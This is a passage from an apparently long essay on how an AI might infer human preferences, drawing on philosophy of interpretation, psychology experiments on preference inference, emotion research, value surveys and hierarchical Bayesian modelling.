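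This is a reason to doubt that an AI could begin with only a standard of error. If Lewis is right, knowing how desires work leaves too many candidates for what a person wants, so the interpreter also needs some idea of what people tend to desire. That idea can be fairly thin, though. The interpreter has to rule out a desire for saucers of mud but doesn't need a view about whether people like pudding.

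Lewis took the term "charity" from a debate that Donald Davidson had shaped. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* explains that Davidson was interested in how someone could interpret a speaker of a wholly unknown language. The interpreter needs to know what the speaker believes to work out what the words mean, and needs to know what the words mean to work out what the speaker believes. Davidson's interpreter starts by assuming that the speaker is mostly consistent and mostly right about obvious things. If the speaker keeps making the same sound when a rabbit runs past, the sound probably has to do with rabbits. The interpreter then revises the guesses about belief and meaning together after hearing more speech. Davidson thought that nobody could interpret anyone without this principle of charity, so the interpreter can drop any particular guess but must keep the principle.

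Richard Grandy proposed a different principle, the principle of humanity, in 1973. In Daniel Dennett's wording, quoted in MDWiki's *Principle of humanity*, it is to attribute to people "the propositional attitudes one supposes one would have oneself in those circumstances". Propositional attitudes are states such as beliefs and desires. An observer using this principle can infer different values from one using a crude principle of charity. Suppose a guest with a nut allergy refuses a nut-free cake because the label wrongly lists nuts. An observer who assumes the guest's beliefs are true will conclude that the guest dislikes the cake. An observer who asks what anyone would believe after reading that label will conclude that the guest is being careful and may well love cake. Lewis's improved version of charity leads to the same conclusion as the principle of humanity.

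Several interpretations may still fit. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* gives Davidson's example of a speaker who calls emeralds "blue". The speaker might mean green by "blue", or might mean blue and be wrong about emeralds. Davidson held that no fact about the world decides between these, and that this is as harmless as being able to measure temperature in either Celsius or Fahrenheit. The comparison works better for translating people than for helping them. The warmer of two rooms is the same on either scale, but which of two evenings went better for the person depends on whether we accept the tempted or the forgetful reading.

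### Karl and others of his kind

In *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*, Lewis (1983) corrected his own statement of the problem, which he had come to think was too individualistic. He gives the example of a mass-produced pocket calculator, in which a certain hardware state counts as having a particular number in register 17 because of what that state does in calculators of that model generally. If a factory defect gives the state different effects in one calculator, we would still say that this calculator has that number in register 17 when it is in that state. In the same way, Karl might desire fame because he is in the state that amounts to a desire for fame in people generally, even if the best interpretation of Karl alone would never mention fame.

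Elliott concludes that to solve the problem for Karl "we must first solve the problem for Karl's kind". Of the philosophers discussed here, he comes closest to saying plainly that a model of people has to come before a model of one person. But "first" need not mean earlier in time. Lewis is explaining what makes Karl's desires the desires they are, and someone could agree with him and still learn about Karl and other people at the same time.

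His view can also attribute to an unusual person a desire that nothing in their own conduct supports. Lewis accepted this drawback as a compromise. He thought such exceptions could not be common, because the attributions get their content from what is normal. He also allowed that human brains might differ so much that the relevant kind contained only Karl and versions of Karl in other circumstances. In that case the correction would make little difference.

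### Predicting people and satisfying them

Dennett, whose work builds on that of Davidson and Davidson's teacher W. V. Quine, cared less about what desires are than about why it is useful to attribute them. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes his three "stances". To predict a pot on a burner, we take the physical stance and apply the laws of nature. To predict an alarm clock, we take the design stance and assume that it works as its maker intended. To predict a person or a chess computer, we take the intentional stance and treat it as a rational agent. We work out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and expect it to act accordingly. Dennett thought that if two sets of beliefs and desires predict someone equally well, there may be no further fact about which is the true one, but that the patterns in behaviour that make such predictions possible are real.

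Armstrong builds on this in *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*. His "preference stance" also treats a person as having preferences, without assuming that the person pursues them rationally. Dennett's stance allows for a good deal of irrationality in practice, so the two differ mainly in purpose. People take the intentional stance to predict someone and the preference stance to find out what would satisfy them. As the tempted and forgetful readings show, it's possible to predict someone well without knowing what would satisfy them.

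In daily life, working out what a friend wants and predicting what the friend will do seem to be one task, because knowing the first really does help with the second. Armstrong suspects this is because people's goals, their sense of what is rational and their expectations of others evolved together, so that one mental mechanism, which he calls an empathy machine, serves for both. It makes some explanations easy for humans that would be hard for any other kind of mind. "Thor is angry" is a much more complicated account of lightning than electromagnetism is, yet it came easily to people who already knew what anger was like. He offers this as a conjecture and cites no experiments.

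He concludes from this that a superintelligent AI with all the world's video feeds and all of social science could predict human behaviour perfectly and still decide that humans are fully rational, and he adds that "it would not be wrong."

The commenter Veedrac, whose earlier objection had prompted the post, replied that preferences are facts. Veedrac preferred a happy and meaningful life to one of pure agony, and said that anyone who denied this would be mistaken about the world. Veedrac saw ambiguity only in the numbers people use to represent preferences. Temperature, for example, can be represented by numbers that rise as things get hotter or by numbers that fall, and neither scheme is much simpler. Under the second scheme, a machine that maximised the number might freeze everything, but some things would still be hotter than others. Armstrong answered that a generic outside observer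 would not see any particular set of preferences in us, and that it was enough for us to have them by our own judgment. Veedrac asked whether he would say the same of a superintelligent observer that fully understood what it is like to feel things.

The theorem does not cover an observer who knows what people feel. Someone who knew that a person was in agony would have evidence against the interpretation that people seek out whatever they hate, but only by assuming that agony is bad for the person who feels it. Hardly anyone would reject that assumption. But knowing what people feel settles less than Veedrac needs it to. The tempted eater may enjoy the food and regret eating it later that night. Both feelings are real, and an observer who knew about both would still have to decide which one to go by.

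### Frogs, sweets and electric shocks

Philosophers can say what an interpreter would have to assume, but finding out what people do assume takes experiments. Some of the earliest tested toddlers. In 1997 the psychologists Betty Repacholi and Alison Gopnik had an experimenter show delight at raw broccoli and disgust at crackers, then hold out a hand for some food. Fourteen-month-olds mostly handed over the crackers, which they liked themselves. Eighteen-month-olds tended to hand over the broccoli.

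According to a summary in *A Rational Framework for Group-Based Selective Social Learning* (2025), by preschool age children also notice when a choice doesn't look like random sampling. Suppose a fifth of the toys in a large box are frogs, and a puppet takes out five toys, all of them frogs. Picking blindly would produce this about once in 3,000 tries, so the puppet probably likes frogs. If the box contains only frogs, the same five frogs are no evidence that the puppet likes them. A child who reasons like this assumes that puppets tend to take what they like, but doesn't need to assume anything about whether puppets usually like frogs.

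Adults seem to make assumptions about what others like, and a 2011 study shows how much difference these make. In *Evaluating the inverse decision-making approach to preference learning*, Jern, Lucas and Kemp gave 43 students 47 cards. Each card showed bags of sweets and marked the bag someone had chosen, which always contained a sweet called x. The students sorted the cards by how strongly each one suggested that the chooser liked x. The top card showed someone choosing a bag with only x in it over a bag of four other sweets. Cards with only one bag available ranked near the bottom.

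Jern and colleagues compared the students' order with that of a Bayesian model. The model adds up the values of the sweets in each bag and assumes that people choose by the Boltzmann rule. It starts with a bell curve of possible values for each kind of sweet, with an average of 4, which leaves only about a 2 per cent chance that somebody dislikes it. The model's ranking differed from the students' average ranking by 2.3 places per card. The difference was 7.0 places for a rule based only on how surprising the choice was, and 17.8 for one based only on how likely the choice would be if x were the chooser's favourite.

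In a second experiment, 42 other students sorted the same cards, with electric shocks to different parts of the body in place of sweets, and judged how tolerable the chooser found shock x. The only change the model needed was an average value of −4 instead of 4. On one card, the chooser takes x alone and turns down the other four. If every sweet had exactly the average value, the chance of that choice would be about 6 in a million, so it suggests that the chooser strongly likes x. If every shock had the average value, almost everyone would take one shock over four, so the choice is almost no evidence of how tolerable x is. The evidence and the rule of choice are the same in both cases. The conclusions differ because people already know that sweets are nice and shocks are not, which is a small prior over typical values.

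The students also agreed less about the shocks than about the sweets. After Jern and colleagues removed two outliers from the sweets data, 33 of the remaining 41 students fell into a single cluster. For the shocks, 39 students remained, of whom 29 fell into four clusters and 10 fit no cluster. The largest cluster, of 12 students, ranked the cards by whether x seemed more tolerable than the other shocks. Another 8 students ranked them by how tolerable x seemed in itself. So two people who agree that shocks are bad may still draw different conclusions from the same choice.

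### How values combine

A single score for each sweet is a very simple picture of what somebody wants. Bergen, Evans and Tenenbaum, in *Learning Structured Preferences*, tested whether people also take account of how goods work together. If A and B are the amounts of two goods and α is a weight between 0 and 1, economists distinguish three common patterns:

- Substitutes, such as two brands of cherry soda: u = αA + (1 − α)B
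- Complements, such as bicycle wheels and frames: u = min(αA, (1 − α)B)
- Cobb–Douglas goods, such as days on a beach and days on a cruise: u = A^α × B^(1−α)

With complements, more of one good is useless without more of the other. With Cobb–Douglas goods it still helps, but less and less.

In one scenario, John once chose three days on the beach and four on a cruise over four on the beach and two on a cruise. This year he can have five days of each, or eight on the beach and two on a cruise. With a weight of α = 0.6 on beach days, the substitutes formula and the Cobb–Douglas formula both fit his earlier choice, but they rank this year's options differently. The substitutes formula gives 5.6 for the holiday with eight beach days and 5 for the even split, while the Cobb–Douglas formula gives 4.6 and 5. An observer who assumes the wrong formula will therefore recommend the wrong holiday, even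 with the right weight and an accurate record of what John chose.

Bergen and colleagues gave 480 people recruited online a selection from 11 such scenarios, with varying numbers. The matching formula fitted people's answers best in all four scenarios about substitutes and in three of the four about complements. In two of the three Cobb–Douglas scenarios, the substitutes formula fitted better. People evidently knew that wheels need frames, but there is no evidence that they treated beach and cruise days as anything more complex than substitutes. Simple rules that calculate no utilities, such as matching the proportions of the earlier choice, did about as well in some cases, although they missed how strongly people favoured one option over another. The model starts with the knowledge that wheels and frames go together, as participants presumably did, and Bergen and colleagues did not try to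 explain how anyone learns this.

### The doughnut shop on the way to the café

The person choosing makes no mistakes in any of these experiments. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) allowed for two kinds of mistake: false beliefs and inconsistency over time. It modelled the second with hyperbolic discounting, which divides the value of a reward d days away by 1 + kd, where k is how impatient the person is. With k = 1, $100 today is worth 100 and $110 tomorrow is worth 55, so the person takes the $100. If the same two rewards are 30 and 31 days away, they are worth 3.23 and 3.44, so the person plans to wait for the $110, but takes the $100 when the thirtieth day comes.

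In their stories, people walk across a grid to find lunch. Alice takes the shortest path towards a vegetarian café, passes a doughnut shop and goes in. Another branch of the shop was closer to where she started, so her route makes little sense if she simply wanted a doughnut, but it makes sense if she set out for the café without foreseeing the temptation. Beth has similar tastes but foresees the temptation, so she takes a longer route that avoids the shop. The model tests many combinations of tastes, beliefs, impatience and randomness to find which make the observed path likely.

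In the first experiment, 120 people rated explanations of these walks. They knew that the walker had accurate information, and they had seen two earlier trips that suggested a preference for the café. They rated giving in to temptation highest for Alice's route and avoiding temptation highest for Beth's. In the second experiment, 31 people explained Alice's route and 40 explained Beth's in their own words, without seeing the earlier trips or being told that the walker was well informed. They mentioned false beliefs and ordinary preferences more often than temptation. For example, Alice might not have known about the nearer branch or might have liked the farther one better, and Beth might have been heading for a noodle shop that turned out to be closed.

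The model ranked the explanations similarly. Evans and colleagues point out that temptation explains Alice's walk only if she likes the café just slightly more than the doughnuts, and an explanation that needs such a narrow range of values is less probable. The ranking also roughly fits Lewis's Rationalization Principle. Without other information, people look for a belief or a taste that makes the action sensible before they call it weakness, but the earlier trips to the café were enough to change their minds.

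In the third experiment, 50 people saw someone eat at the doughnut shop twice and at the café once, taking Beth's roundabout route to the café. Of the 50, 54 per cent concluded that the person preferred the café, a conclusion to which the model gave a probability of 0.59. Evans and colleagues describe this as a majority, but their margin of error of 7 points either way includes an even split, and the usual formula for 50 people gives a margin twice as large. The result hardly shows that people agree about what this person wanted, but it is better evidence against the simple idea that people assume someone likes best whatever they choose most often, since nearly everyone would then have answered "doughnuts".

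### Using oneself as evidence

Under Grandy's principle, an interpreter asks what they would think and want in the other person's place. Psychologists who hold the simulation theory believe that people actually do this, applying their own reasoning to the other person's situation. Supporters of the rival theory-theory believe that people rely on something more like a scientific theory of how minds work. If simulation theory is right, people may not need a separate model of typical values, because each person uses themselves as the typical human being.

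Cuzzolin (2026), in *A Formal Definition and Meta-model for a Machine Theory of Mind*, notes that several writers want to get beyond this dichotomy. He proposes that a machine, too, should use its own thinking to simulate others when it has no evidence about them. This works for people because the simulator and the person simulated are both human. A machine's simulations of people would be accurate only to the extent that its thinking resembled theirs.

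Psychologists have long known of a "false consensus effect", in which people who make a certain choice think it is more common than people who make the opposite choice do. Robyn Dawes argued in 1989 that much of this is sound statistics, because your own choice is a sample of one, which is better evidence about other people than none. Suppose you know nothing about how many people like coriander, so any proportion from none to all seems equally likely. By Bayes' theorem, the expected proportion who like it becomes two thirds if you taste it and like it, or one third if you dislike it.

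But the effect should fade as other evidence comes in. If you also ask 20 people and 10 of them like coriander, you should estimate that about 52 per cent of people like it if you do, and about 48 per cent if you don't. Someone whose estimate still depended heavily on their own taste would be making a mistake.

Tarantola, Kumaran and colleagues (2017), in *Prior preferences beneficially influence social and non-social learning*, found that people learning another person's preferences used their own as a prior. This prior affected the learning only temporarily, and it improved their performance. But their own preferences also had a lasting influence on how they made each choice, which is harder to defend on Dawes's reasoning. The same influences appeared in a second experiment where the task was not about another person, so this may be a general habit of learning rather than a special method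 for understanding minds. People learning about a person did seem to have one further advantage, because they also used their knowledge of which preferences were popular. This looks like a prior over typical values in addition to the prior based on oneself.

The 2025 work on selective social learning uses the same comparison with oneself in a theory of how a rational learner should decide whom to copy. The learner infers each person's utility function from that person's choices, using the Boltzmann rule, and gives more weight to people whose inferred values resemble the learner's own. The work assumes that people can infer preferences, citing the studies of children and the study by Jern and colleagues, so it extends those experiments without retesting them.

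### Does agreement show that the assumptions are right?

The people in these experiments often agreed with one another and with a Bayesian model, but this doesn't show that they were right about what the choosers wanted. The choosers in the experiments on sweets, holidays and lunches were all fictional, so nobody could ask Alice, for example, whether she had wanted the café. Evans and colleagues could measure only how closely people's interpretations matched each other and the model's. They justify this by assuming that people are experts at such inferences in simple, familiar situations.

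The assumption is reasonable for predicting behaviour. Someone who constantly misjudged what friends would do next would find out and have reason to revise their idea of people. Tarantola and colleagues could report that people's priors helped their performance because there was a real answer to compare with. People can't check the tempted reading against the forgetful one in this way, because both predict the same behaviour. If everyone made the same mistake about which desires count, they would see no sign of it in daily life.

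Agreement is also weaker evidence when the people who agree are not independent. Suppose each of 51 judges has a 60 per cent chance of being right. If they judge independently, the majority will be right more than 90 per cent of the time. If they all rely on one shared assumption, the majority will be right 60 per cent of the time, like a single judge. If Armstrong is right about the empathy machine, human observers have inherited much the same assumptions. They also acquire tastes from each other. Moutoussis, Dolan and Dayan (2016) observe in *How People Use Social Information to Find out What to Want* that people's tastes tend to move towards those of others even when conformity earns no reward. They suggest that people are unsure of their own tastes and treat other people's preferences as evidence about them. This would make a person's own taste a better guide to a neighbour's, but it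 would also make agreement between the two weaker evidence.

Lewis would object that agreement is more than evidence here. If common sense defines what a desire is, then people who apply it correctly cannot all be wrong about which states are desires, any more than competent chess players could all be wrong about how a bishop moves. He imagines someone complaining that charity relies only on our own opinion of what Karl ought to want, and answers, "Better we should go by an opinion we don't hold?" This reply is strong for cases like agony, on which practically everyone agrees. It is much weaker for the shocks and the doughnuts, on which people disagree. As Elliott explains, Lewis thought that common sense is largely unsettled about unusual cases, because nobody has needed it to cover them. But giving in to a doughnut on the way to a healthy lunch is not unusual. One of the two priorities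 Evans and colleagues named for further work was to find a standard other than human judgement for testing inferences like theirs.

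## What would a model of typical human values contain?

The students who sorted cards about sweets and electric shocks needed to know very little about human values, but a household robot would need to know more. *Mammalian Value Systems* (Sarma and Hay, 2016) describes a hypothetical robot that cooks for a family and recognizes that the family pet is nutritious. The robot has no harmful goal, but its designers never told it that people love their pets. A prior over typical values would have to supply this kind of knowledge.

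### Emotions that people share with rats

Sarma and Hay informally divide human values into mammalian values, human cognition, and several thousand years of social and cultural evolution. Their AI would start with the mammalian values and learn the rest by observing people and studying their books, films and news. They accept that it might not learn everything. Some norms exist only because of food shortages or war, and an AI that had removed the cause might no longer need the norm. That may be so, but somebody has to judge which norms people can do without, and the three-part division doesn't help them decide.

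The mammalian part of the model draws on the work of Jaak Panksepp, who coined the term "affective neuroscience" for the study of how brains produce emotions. Panksepp identified seven emotional systems and wrote their names in capitals to distinguish them from the everyday words. SEEKING drives animals to explore and look for what they need, and RAGE drives them to attack a threat. FEAR makes them freeze and then flee. LUST leads to courtship, and CARE leads to tenderness towards the young. PANIC/GRIEF is the distress of a young animal separated from its mother, and PLAY is the chasing and wrestling through which young animals form bonds.

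Panksepp located these systems by stimulating animals' brains, giving the animals drugs and damaging selected parts of their brains. *Selected Principles of Pankseppian Affective Neuroscience* (Davis and Montag, 2019) describes an early experiment in which he used electrical stimulation to produce two kinds of attack in rats. The rats worked to switch off the stimulation that made them attack another rat in a rage, but they worked to get more of the stimulation that made them hunt a mouse. Much of these systems seems to lie below the cortex, the outer layer of the brain, which is large in humans. In another experiment, 16 graduate students spent half an hour watching two young rats, one intact and one that had lost its cortex soon after birth, and most of them picked the intact rat as the damaged one.

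Brain research doesn't get around Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, because the conclusion that rats dislike being enraged depends on assuming that rats work for what they like. But that assumption is easier to accept about rats than about people.

### What a better starting point would buy

Sarma and Hay expect an AI with a better prior to learn from fewer examples, and so to do less damage while it is still learning. Suppose the robot treats the family cat as a possible ingredient until the odds that the family loves it reach 10,000 to 1. Suppose people stroke animals they love three times as often as animals they mean to eat, so the odds triple each time the robot sees somebody stroke the cat. The robot has to see this nine times if it starts at even odds, but only three times if it starts at 1,000 to 1 because its prior reflects that people usually love the animals they live with. The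 same prior would slow the robot down on a farm that keeps rabbits for meat, where it would need seven equally strong observations in the other direction before the odds favoured the rabbits being food.

But the mammalian part of the model can't supply that 1,000 to 1. CARE makes mammals tender towards their young but doesn't explain why a family that dotes on a cat eats beef. Sarma and Hay themselves say the difference between the animals people love and the animals they eat is far from obvious. That difference is largely cultural, so the robot would have to learn it from people. The list also omits hunger, which Panksepp classed as a bodily drive, not an emotion, so a robot cook that began with the seven systems alone wouldn't know about hunger.

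The proposal is also not yet a prior in the mathematical sense, because it includes no probabilities, no strengths for the seven systems and no rule for what happens when FEAR and CARE conflict. Sarma and Hay acknowledge that they left out considerable detail, including the specifics of inverse reinforcement learning and the competing theories in neuroscience. They also offer no standard for what counts as an error, so SEEKING could explain why the dessert eater comes to the table without showing which interpretation of the behavior is right.

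### Are there seven basic emotions?

Researchers who believe in basic emotions disagree about what they are. *Music Communicates Affects, Not Basic Emotions* notes that every theorist has proposed a different list, of between two and ten emotions. *Basic Emotions or Constructed Emotions* (van Heijst, Kret and Ploeger, 2023) says there is consensus on at least happiness, sadness, fear, anger and disgust, but disgust is not among Panksepp's seven primary emotions. Davis and Montag, who broadly accept Panksepp's framework, think much more research is needed to be sure how many primary emotions there are.

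The anatomy is uncertain too. Sarma and Hay place part of the FEAR system in the amygdala, a structure deep in each half of the brain. *Comparative neuroanatomy of emotion expression* describes a patient, S.M., who had lost both amygdalae and handled snakes and spiders without apparent fear. But Davis and Montag describe another patient who lost both amygdalae and much of his cortex to encephalitis. His wife and the researchers who examined him reported that he still showed a full range of appropriate emotions.

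The psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett rejects a fixed list. In her theory of constructed emotion, the brain's main task is to keep the body working, and people interpret the sensations this produces using concepts they have learned, such as "anger". If she is right, the categories in which people feel things come largely from experience and language, and research on rats will not reveal them. Some evidence for her view comes from a meta-analysis of brain scans that found no regions specific to fear, disgust, anger or sadness, although defenders of basic emotions have since stopped looking for single regions. Van Heijst and colleagues also know of no experiments with infants that test Barrett's theory.

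They conclude that the two camps are explaining different things, one emotion and the other feeling. Their *Beyond Right and Wrong* (2025) still found the camps divided. If the distinction between emotion and feeling holds, animal research could contribute to a prior over how people react. But what people value presumably depends a good deal on how things feel to them, and animals are least informative about that.

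Sarma and Hay raised some of these doubts themselves. In *AI Safety and Reproducibility* (2017), written with Adam Safron, they called for a systematic effort to replicate the research that a model of human values would depend on. They cited low replication rates in several sciences and Barrett's criticism that much of the work on animal emotions relies on questionable interpretations. They wanted to start with "linchpin" results, which would raise confidence in a whole body of work if confirmed.

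*Integrative Biological Simulation, Neuropsychology, and AI Safety* (2018) collects candidate studies and adds another way of dividing human values, into rewards that all mammals share, rewards with specifically human elaborations, and the products of deliberation and culture. Storytelling and gift-giving count as human elaborations here, while the earlier division had no obvious place for them outside culture. How much of a person's values an AI should start with depends on where the boundary between human elaborations and culture lies, and people still judge that informally.

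### Asking people what matters to them

Psychologists who study values with surveys have numerical data, which Sarma and Hay lack. Shalom Schwartz defined basic values as broad goals that guide people across many situations, and distinguished ten: self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity, tradition, benevolence (concern for people close to oneself) and universalism (concern for everyone and for nature). The European Social Survey has measured these values by briefly describing 21 imaginary people and asking respondents how much each one is like them, on a scale from 1 to 6. For example, a person who wants to be rich and own expensive things represents power.

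In *Sharing the Same Political Ideology Yet Endorsing Different Values*, Hanel, Zarzeczna and Haddock analysed survey answers from 40,185 people in 20 European countries and Israel, collected in 2014 and 2015. Among the 18,705 who placed themselves in the political centre, differences between countries accounted for an average of 8 per cent of the variation in how much people held each value, ranging from 2 per cent for stimulation to 12 per cent for benevolence. The highest figure for any political group was 21 per cent, for how much people on the far left valued power.

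Most of the variation in values is between people in the same country. Suppose the scores for a value follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 across all countries. If countries account for 8 per cent of the variance, the standard deviation within a country is √0.92, or 0.96. Knowing someone's country therefore reduces the uncertainty about their score by only 4 per cent. Two people from the same country differ by 1.08 on average, and two people from different countries by 1.13.

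Some of the variation within countries is measurement error, because two or three questions don't measure a value precisely. The median consistency of the answers was 0.59, where 1 would be perfect. But even if 41 per cent of all the variation were error, the countries' share of the rest would rise only to about 14 per cent. Values also vary systematically within countries. *Valores humanos*, which covers 13 EU countries from 2002 to 2018, found that people's most important values were more strongly associated with social class than with country or age.

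People can differ this much and still agree about what matters most. For example, nearly everyone could put benevolence above power while disagreeing about how far above. *Whence differences in value priorities?* (Fischer and Schwartz, 2011) found more consensus than disagreement in three large datasets, one from 67 countries. People almost everywhere gave high importance to values connected with autonomy, relationships and competence. Only conformity looked like a good candidate for distinguishing one culture from another. *Value Hierarchies across Cultures* (Schwartz and Bardi, 2001) recommends comparing any group's priorities with the baseline that cultures share.

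A common baseline with a measured spread around it is already a simple prior. But an AI that uses it must assume that people report accurately what matters to them and that the questions keep the same meaning. *Measurement invariance of human values across time and countries* analyses 374,565 responses to the European Social Survey from 2002 to 2024. Schwartz's model fits the data as a whole, but the answers kept the same relationship to the underlying values over time in only 17 of the 35 countries with repeated surveys. In the other 18, a one-point rise in the answers may reflect a different change in the underlying value from one survey to the next.

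### Scorpions and flu jabs

An AI's estimate of a person's values can be perfect for the outcomes the person has been able to communicate a view on and wrong for all the others. The philosopher Paul de Font-Reaulx calls this the value generalisation problem in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025). For example, he would mind a scorpion in his bedroom, but he has never found one there and no survey asks about it, so an AI that had watched him all his life would have no record of his attitude. The problem gets worse as AI becomes more capable, because a system that can bring about more outcomes needs to know what people think of more of them.

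Statistics can fill some of the gaps. Spotify, for example, can use what someone and other listeners already play to predict whether that person will like an unfamiliar band. De Font-Reaulx doubts that this will work for every part of life, because many values depend on highly personal circumstances and there are no data on future inventions and catastrophes.

People manage without such data. De Font-Reaulx has never met the cousin of Emmanuel Macron, the French president, but he is confident that the cousin doesn't want a scorpion in the bedroom either. He infers this from things the cousin almost certainly does value, such as staying healthy. In the same way, someone called Miriam may value being vaccinated because she values not having the flu. He expresses the value of an outcome o as

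V(o) = r(o) + Σ Impact(o, xᵢ)

Here r(o) is the value of the outcome for its own sake, and the sum adds up its effects on other outcomes x₁, x₂ and so on. Each effect is a difference in expected value:

Impact(o, x) = [V(x)P(x | o) + V(¬x)P(¬x | o)] − [V(x)P(x | ¬o) + V(¬x)P(¬x | ¬o)]

The sign ¬ means "not", and P stands for the person's own probability estimates. Suppose Miriam scores having the flu at −10 and not having it at 0, and thinks that vaccination would reduce her risk from 20 per cent to 5 per cent. The expected values are −0.5 with the vaccine and −2 without it, so the vaccine's impact is 1.5. If she dislikes the needle enough to score it at −0.3, being vaccinated is worth 1.2 to her, and she will probably book an appointment. If she were already immune, being vaccinated would be worth −0.3.

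An AI can also reason backwards from what a person does to what they want. If it sees Miriam getting vaccinated, it can infer that she wants to avoid the flu, and therefore that she would rather not sit next to a coughing stranger. De Font-Reaulx thinks that inverse reinforcement learning tends to miss such connections, because it represents values as a single score for each outcome and leaves out why a person wants it. A system that recorded only that vaccination was rewarding might keep offering Miriam injections even if she was already immune.

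The probabilities in the formula are Miriam's own. If she believed the vaccine would raise her risk to 30 per cent, its impact would be −1, even though she would dislike the flu just as much. A model of typical people therefore has to contain typical beliefs as well as typical desires. False beliefs also make a standard of error necessary again. De Font-Reaulx asks, but does not answer, whether an AI should help someone to smoke if they want to only because they believe smoking is harmless.

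### Are human values too complex for this?

De Font-Reaulx presents his argument as a reply to the widespread belief that human values are irreducibly complex. He cites *Fake Utility Functions*, a 2007 essay in which the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky describes the human brain as containing "a thousand shards of desire". A mother, for example, loves her daughter for her own sake, not because she has worked out that doing so serves some other goal. In *Complexity of value*, Yudkowsky applies the same idea to the philosopher William Frankena's long list of things people value for their own sake, including knowledge, beauty, friendship, freedom and adventure.

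Yudkowsky accepts that these goods often promote one another. A little more freedom can make someone happier, for example. To test whether freedom matters only as a means to happiness, he asks whether something else would achieve happiness better. An AI that cared only about happiness and had enough power could produce many maximally happy brains with no freedom at all. Anyone who objects to this values freedom for its own sake.

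De Font-Reaulx's formula doesn't conflict with any of this. It explains how valuations of countless outcomes can follow from basic values and beliefs, but it doesn't limit the number of basic values, so r could have a thousand entries. His own examples of what people value include the preservation of the tiger. If people wanted tigers only for the pleasure of watching them on film, computer-generated tigers would do just as well, but many people would still be sorry if the real ones died out. Either tigers matter in themselves, or they matter because of something else that matters in itself, such as wild nature. He is right that values have a structure that makes many of them predictable, but the list of basic values could still be long.

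A long list of values matters more for judging some outcomes than others. Almost everything on Frankena's list counts against a global catastrophe, so an AI that had learned only half the list would still predict that people don't want one. The dangerous outcomes are those that do well on every value the AI has learned but badly on one it has missed. Yudkowsky imagines trying to teach an AI what worthwhile happiness is. The AI first proposes a brain with a wire in its pleasure centre and, after more explanation, a person living in a simulation, where the friendships aren't real. An AI that searches for the highest score it can reach is likely to find outcomes like these. De Font-Reaulx's method deals well with scorpions but gives much less protection against such outcomes.

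Yudkowsky also argues that most long strings of data can't be compressed much, so most attempts to reduce human values to a simple principle should fail. This argument is weaker because it applies to strings chosen at random, whereas human values come from evolution and history. Sarma and Hay are in effect guessing that part of that history is simple enough to summarise.

A population prior may be more useful if values are complex than if they are simple. Yudkowsky's thesis is about an AI that must act without observing people further, so it allows for an AI that learns a long list of values from them. If people largely share that list, an AI could learn it once and then learn only how each new person differs. The prior would help much less if the list is long and mostly personal. The surveys found a lot of agreement, but on ten very broad categories of values, where people agree most easily.

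### Which people count as typical?

A model of the "typical human" may describe only the societies that researchers happened to study. Fischer and Schwartz's data covered 67 countries but came from students and teachers. Hanel and colleagues had representative samples, almost all of them European. Van Heijst and colleagues report that when people sorted photographs of faces by emotion, Americans' piles matched Western researchers' categories better than the piles made by people from a remote traditional society. According to *The relational ground of emotion*, East Asian participants in one study saw four categories where Western theory has six, and Trobriand Islanders in another thought the standard "fearful" face was threatening.

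Jackson and Medvedev (2024), in *Worldwide divergence of values*, examined surveys of 406,185 people in 76 national cultures between 1981 and 2022 and found that the cultures' values had moved further apart. The gap widened most for values that emphasise tolerance and self-expression, especially between rich Western countries and the rest of the world. This is compatible with the small share of variation that Hanel and colleagues attribute to countries, because Hanel's team studied different values in a much narrower range of places.

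One reply is that a population prior can represent how people vary as well as their average. An AI could expect most people to care about security while allowing that some care very little about it, and that the average differs between societies. This answers the complaint that no single person is typical. But the AI has to estimate the variation from data too, and a narrow sample is likely to make the estimate too small. Suppose a society's average on some value is one standard deviation from the worldwide mean, measured on the scale of differences between individuals. If countries account for 8 per cent of the variance, as they do in the European data, an average at least that far from the mean should occur in about 1 society in 2,500. If the true share worldwide were 20 per cent, it would occur in about 1 in 40. An AI that relied on the European figure would be far too slow to accept evidence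 that a society was this unusual.

Societies may also differ in ways that a wider spread can't capture. If the Trobriand Islanders' categories of emotion aren't the ones on the questionnaire, no set of scores will describe them, so the prior must also give some probability to its categories being wrong. This extra caution makes learning slower. A robot that allowed for more kinds of household might put the odds that a family loves its cat at 20 to 1 instead of 1,000 to 1, and it would then have to see somebody stroke the cat six times instead of three before ruling out cooking it.

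## How can a prior over people be learned and then fitted to one person?

A robot cook might start with odds of 1,000 to 1 that a family loves its cat, or a more cautious 20 to 1. Its designers could guess these odds, or the robot could observe many families, work out how they vary, and use the same observations to learn about each family in particular. Statisticians call the second approach hierarchical Bayesian modelling. Psychologists and economists use it when they have little data on each person, and since 2018 machine-learning researchers have trained neural networks to do roughly the same thing.

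### Learning about one diner from the others

A diner's choice tendency is the logarithm of their odds of eating dessert. It is 0 for someone who eats dessert on half of all nights and 0.85 for someone who eats it on 70 nights in 100. The tendency describes only behavior. It equals the value the person puts on dessert if the choice isn't affected by something like a temptation they don't endorse. Pooling data from many people doesn't remove the effect of a temptation they all share, because the temptation raises the population's average too.

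A hierarchical model has two levels. At the lower level, each person i has a tendency vᵢ, which determines how probable their record of dinners is. At the upper level, tendencies vary across the population around a mean μ with standard deviation τ. In the usual version, which *Sequential sampling models in computational psychiatry* (2013) applies to models of decision-making, individual parameters follow a normal distribution around the group's mean. Bayes' theorem then gives the individuals and the population together:

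P(v₁, …, v_N, μ, τ | data) ∝ P(μ, τ) × ∏ P(vᵢ | μ, τ) × P(dataᵢ | vᵢ)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", and ∏ means a product over all N people. P(μ, τ) is what the observer assumed about the population before seeing anyone, and it can be very vague.

With a large sample, an observer can estimate the population without knowing any one person's tendency accurately, so it isn't circular to then use the population to estimate each person's tendency. Suppose the observer watches thousands of people for ten nights each, and they eat dessert on five nights on average. If everyone had a tendency of exactly 0, chance alone would give these counts a standard deviation of 1.6 nights. If the observed standard deviation is 2.5, the extra spread must come from differences between people, and a population with μ = 0 and τ = 1 produces about that much.

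The estimate for a particular person is then a weighted average of their own record and the population mean. If s is the standard error of the estimate from their record alone,

estimate = w × (own record) + (1 − w) × μ, where w = τ² / (τ² + s²)

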